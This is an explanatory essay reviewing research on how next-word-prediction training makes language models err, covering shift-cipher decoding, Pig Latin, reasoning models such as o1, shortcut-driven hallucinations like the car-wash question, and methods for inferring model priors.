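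McCoy and colleagues start from the problem a model was trained to solve, and call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos* (goal). For a language model, that problem is mainly predicting the next word in internet text. A system built for that may have odd weaknesses when people use it for something else. They compare these weaknesses to human back pain, which arises because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs and walking on two strains the spine.

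### Why an unlikely answer should be harder

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it should not matter whether the original sentence is common.

Bayes' rule explains why it might matter to a language model anyway. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product:

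P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second is how common the candidate is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. But a neural network rarely gives any candidate a probability of exactly zero, so it can still choose a wrong message if that message is common enough.

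In one test, a sentence encoded in rot-13 said that some names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded this as "were changed for security reasons". In rot-13, "chanted" is *punagrq* and "changed" is *punatrq*. Suppose the model's decoding favours "chanted" by 50 to 1, but "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. The combined odds are then 1,000/50, or 20 to 1, for "changed". More precise decoding reduces the influence of common text but does not remove it. If the decoding favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 for "chanted".

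McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Output probability: a model does better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- Task frequency: a model does better at tasks that appear often in its training text, because it has had more practice at judging which outputs fit.
- Input probability: a model sometimes does better when the text it receives is likely. This effect should be weaker, because a model can often handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

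### What the experiments found

They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. The likely sentences came from a news service. To make less likely ones, the researchers replaced some words with improbable but grammatical alternatives, and then shuffled most of the words in the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of GPT-4's results:

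| What varied | Task | Accuracy, likely or common | Accuracy, unlikely or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output probability | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output probability | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input probability | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task frequency | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |

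Decoding tests the effect of the output's probability. The input looks like gibberish whether or not the hidden sentence is likely, so only the output's probability varies much. Encoding reverses this, so it tests the effect of the input's probability. On most tasks, input probability made little or no difference. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have seen in training.

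To study task frequency, McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shift appears in a large collection of web text. The most common were 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use online to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly with each of these shifts and under 3% with any other. Claude 3 also handled some rare shifts well, so it probably had a more general method, but it still did best around 13.

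Pig Latin provides a finer test. Its versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. For example, "and" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". A second text collection contained 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these versions, respectively, and none of a fifth, "andsay". For four of the five models, the version significantly affected how well they encoded text, broadly in line with these counts. The counts are small and come from a stand-in for the models' real training data, but frequency is a good explanation because no version is noticeably harder than another.

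The wrong answers also showed error signatures. When the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely one before encoding it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original word more often than the unlikely one. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When a model can extract almost nothing from the code, its answer depends almost entirely on P(output), which is high for famous quotations because they are very common in text.

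A person who knows how shift ciphers work counts back through the alphabet. The steps are the same for a sensible sentence and a shuffled one, and counting back 12 places is no harder than counting back 13. We therefore expect at most a small gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely sentences, perhaps because a hurried person guesses the end of a word. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less sensitive to probability than models, though they note that people also read likely sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised. They tested no people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

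They also don't claim that models can't do these tasks. Their short prompts asked only for an answer. GPT-4 did much better on ciphers when told to work step by step, although both probability effects remained. A model that can write and run a program can avoid the problem, because a decoding program works equally well on any sentence.

### Which effects remain in reasoning models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models have had much more training in reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the study on a preview of o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

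Task frequency mattered much less. The earlier models had been far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the hidden sentences were unlikely, but about equally well when they were likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms, the rarer task, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both versions.

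The effect of output probability on cipher accuracy was no smaller for o1 than for GPT-4. Accuracy on the least likely sentences rose from 13% for GPT-4 to 47% for o1, and accuracy on the most likely ones rose from 51% to 92%. The gap between the least and most likely sentences was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1. On the other three tasks, both models were also more accurate when the answer was more probable, although o1 did especially well at swapping articles.

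McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect each step as o1 writes its reasoning, or could affect which line of reasoning o1 uses, if it tends to choose those that lead to more plausible answers. They could not check either possibility because OpenAI does not show users o1's full reasoning. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, because they attribute the improvements to reasoning training and the remaining errors to next-word prediction. Predicting how large the improvements or the remaining errors will be would require knowing how much each kind of training contributed.

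Later evidence is more scattered. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved a decoding task, but its visible reasoning repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". This looks like the bias toward plausible answers that McCoy and colleagues had suggested. When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, R1 worked through the letters correctly but then gave a wrong final answer. The correct answer was gibberish, so this is the kind of error expected from such a bias, but individual attempts do not show how often it occurs.

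*BrainBench* (2026) tested more recent models on questions that require common sense. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. Claude's results varied widely by category. It gained 20 points on "default assumption hijack" questions and lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase. Reasoning models were also generally more robust on the counterintuitive problems in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, but wrong suggestions in the prompt still misled them. The most damaging suggestions came with a faulty argument written by another model. The researchers think such arguments resemble correct answers in style and structure. Those arguments may also be more persuasive than the ones the researchers invented.

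### When an association overrides the prompt

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or conflict with the prompt. The paper proposes that a common association from training can outweigh a condition that the prompt states or implies. In one example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, because text usually links short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

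They express the idea as a ratio:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (prior of shortcut / prior of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut / confidence of correct path)

The priors stand for how often each association occurs in the training text. If the shortcut is much more common, the ratio exceeds 1 and the model gives the wrong answer. However, the theorem assumes that the details of the prompt do not favour one path over the other. It therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the deciding condition, and only experiments can establish how often that happens. (In an extension, the prompt can favour the correct path to a limited degree, and a sufficiently common shortcut still wins.)

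Hu and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. The larger test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. Separate questions test whether the model can identify which of the two won the prize.

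The other test has 500 everyday scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. To find tempting associations, Hu and colleagues started from a database of the words that people think of when they hear another word. GPT wrote the scenarios, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed weak ones. The error rates were:

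| Model | Scientists, less reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning | Everyday scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, since Gemini wrote the questions about scientists and GPT and Claude helped produce the scenarios. Some of the scenarios also have debatable answers. In one, the user needs to tell a lighting operator, who is running cues during a live show, where to find a spare cable. The answer key requires a message over the headset or chat, but a person standing nearby might reasonably tap the operator on the shoulder.

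The questions about scientists provide better evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. With less reasoning, Claude's knowledge included both relevant facts for 76% of the questions, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model had an error rate above 3.4%, and most made no errors.

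Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, measuring fame by the length of a person's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of these cases and 13.5% of the others, and the other models showed the same pattern. If the errors come from common associations, one might expect models to favour the more famous scientist instead. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant associations are more specific, such as those between a person and a prize.

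Frequency may also work in both directions. A model has trained on more text about Einstein, which may make it more likely to answer with his name, but it is also more likely to have learned the fact that rules him out. Without counts from the training text, almost any result could fit one of these effects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the relevant frequencies, because the companies keep their training data closed, and that they cannot show frequency is the only cause of any error.

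### Estimating a model's preferences from its answers

Researchers can estimate what a model favours without seeing its training data. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string gives no reason to prefer any of the 26 shifts, including zero, so an unbiased model would give each a probability of 1/26, or about 3.8%. Their model of the answers is

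observed log-ratio = prior log-ratio + evidence in the prompt + noise

where each log-ratio compares one answer's probability with that of a fixed reference answer. When the prompt contains no evidence, the estimated prior is close to the average of the observed log-ratios.

All three models had uneven priors. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's traditional shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The experiment can't separate a prior about ciphers from a general bias toward certain numbers, much as the wagers in "CogBattery" couldn't separate caution from a bias toward a label. Asking the same models to guess a house number between 0 and 25 would help show whether their preferences are specific to ciphers.

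Cheng and colleagues also used the method on questions about social groups that give too little information to answer. An ordinary bias score compares stereotyped answers with anti-stereotyped ones. A model that gives these answers 55% and 40% of the time has the same 15-point difference as one that gives them 20% and 5% of the time, but the first answers "unknown" in only 5% of cases and the second in 75%. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion, but it rarely chose "unknown" for disability and usually did for religion.

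### When psychology and training predict the same error

The car-wash mistake has a psychological explanation too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls it salience bias, because the stated distance stands out and the need to bring the car is left unstated. When asked to add numbers and then square the sum, Codex tends to square the numbers first. This error fits both the availability heuristic and a language model's tendency to produce common text.

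Psychology's main contribution is controlled designs and human data to compare with. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses a matched control to study the car-wash question in seven models. It varies the distance and compares the car wash with a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, and even a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive" (e^2.2 ≈ 9).

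The curves for the car wash had nearly the same shape as those for the coffee shop, but lay between 2.0 and 10.1 points lower, depending on the model. A model that fully used the need for a car would choose driving at every distance, so its curve would be flat. In these models, the need for a car counted as a fixed amount of evidence to weigh against the distance. Suppose it is worth −4 and a short distance is worth +6. The total is +2, and the model's answer is to walk. At a longer distance worth −1, the total is −5, and the model's answer is correctly to drive, although the need for a car has not changed.

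Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, but this does not separate the two explanations because it removes both a prominent number and a phrase that text often links with walking. A better test would keep the distance prominent but word it in a way that text rarely links with walking. The prompt could say, for example, that the car wash is a quarter of a furlong away, which is about 50 metres. If frequency causes the error, models should recommend walking in fewer of their answers. If prominence causes it, the unusual unit should reduce the error only slightly, or even increase it. The coffee-shop question would show whether the models understood the unit.

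Changing the training text would test the effect of frequency more directly. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, but add many more passages about people walking short distances to one copy's training text. Both copies would answer identical car-wash questions, so the prompts could not explain a difference in their error rates.

Training analysis is most useful where psychology offers no hypothesis. No theory of human bias predicts that a model would decode a cipher with a shift of 13 but fail with a shift of 12, or that adding "-hay" to a word would be harder than adding "-way". Researchers can also count how often each shift or suffix appears in a collection of text before they test any model. It is much harder to count how often people online treat a short distance as a reason to walk, so the training explanation is better supported for ciphers than for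 the car wash example.
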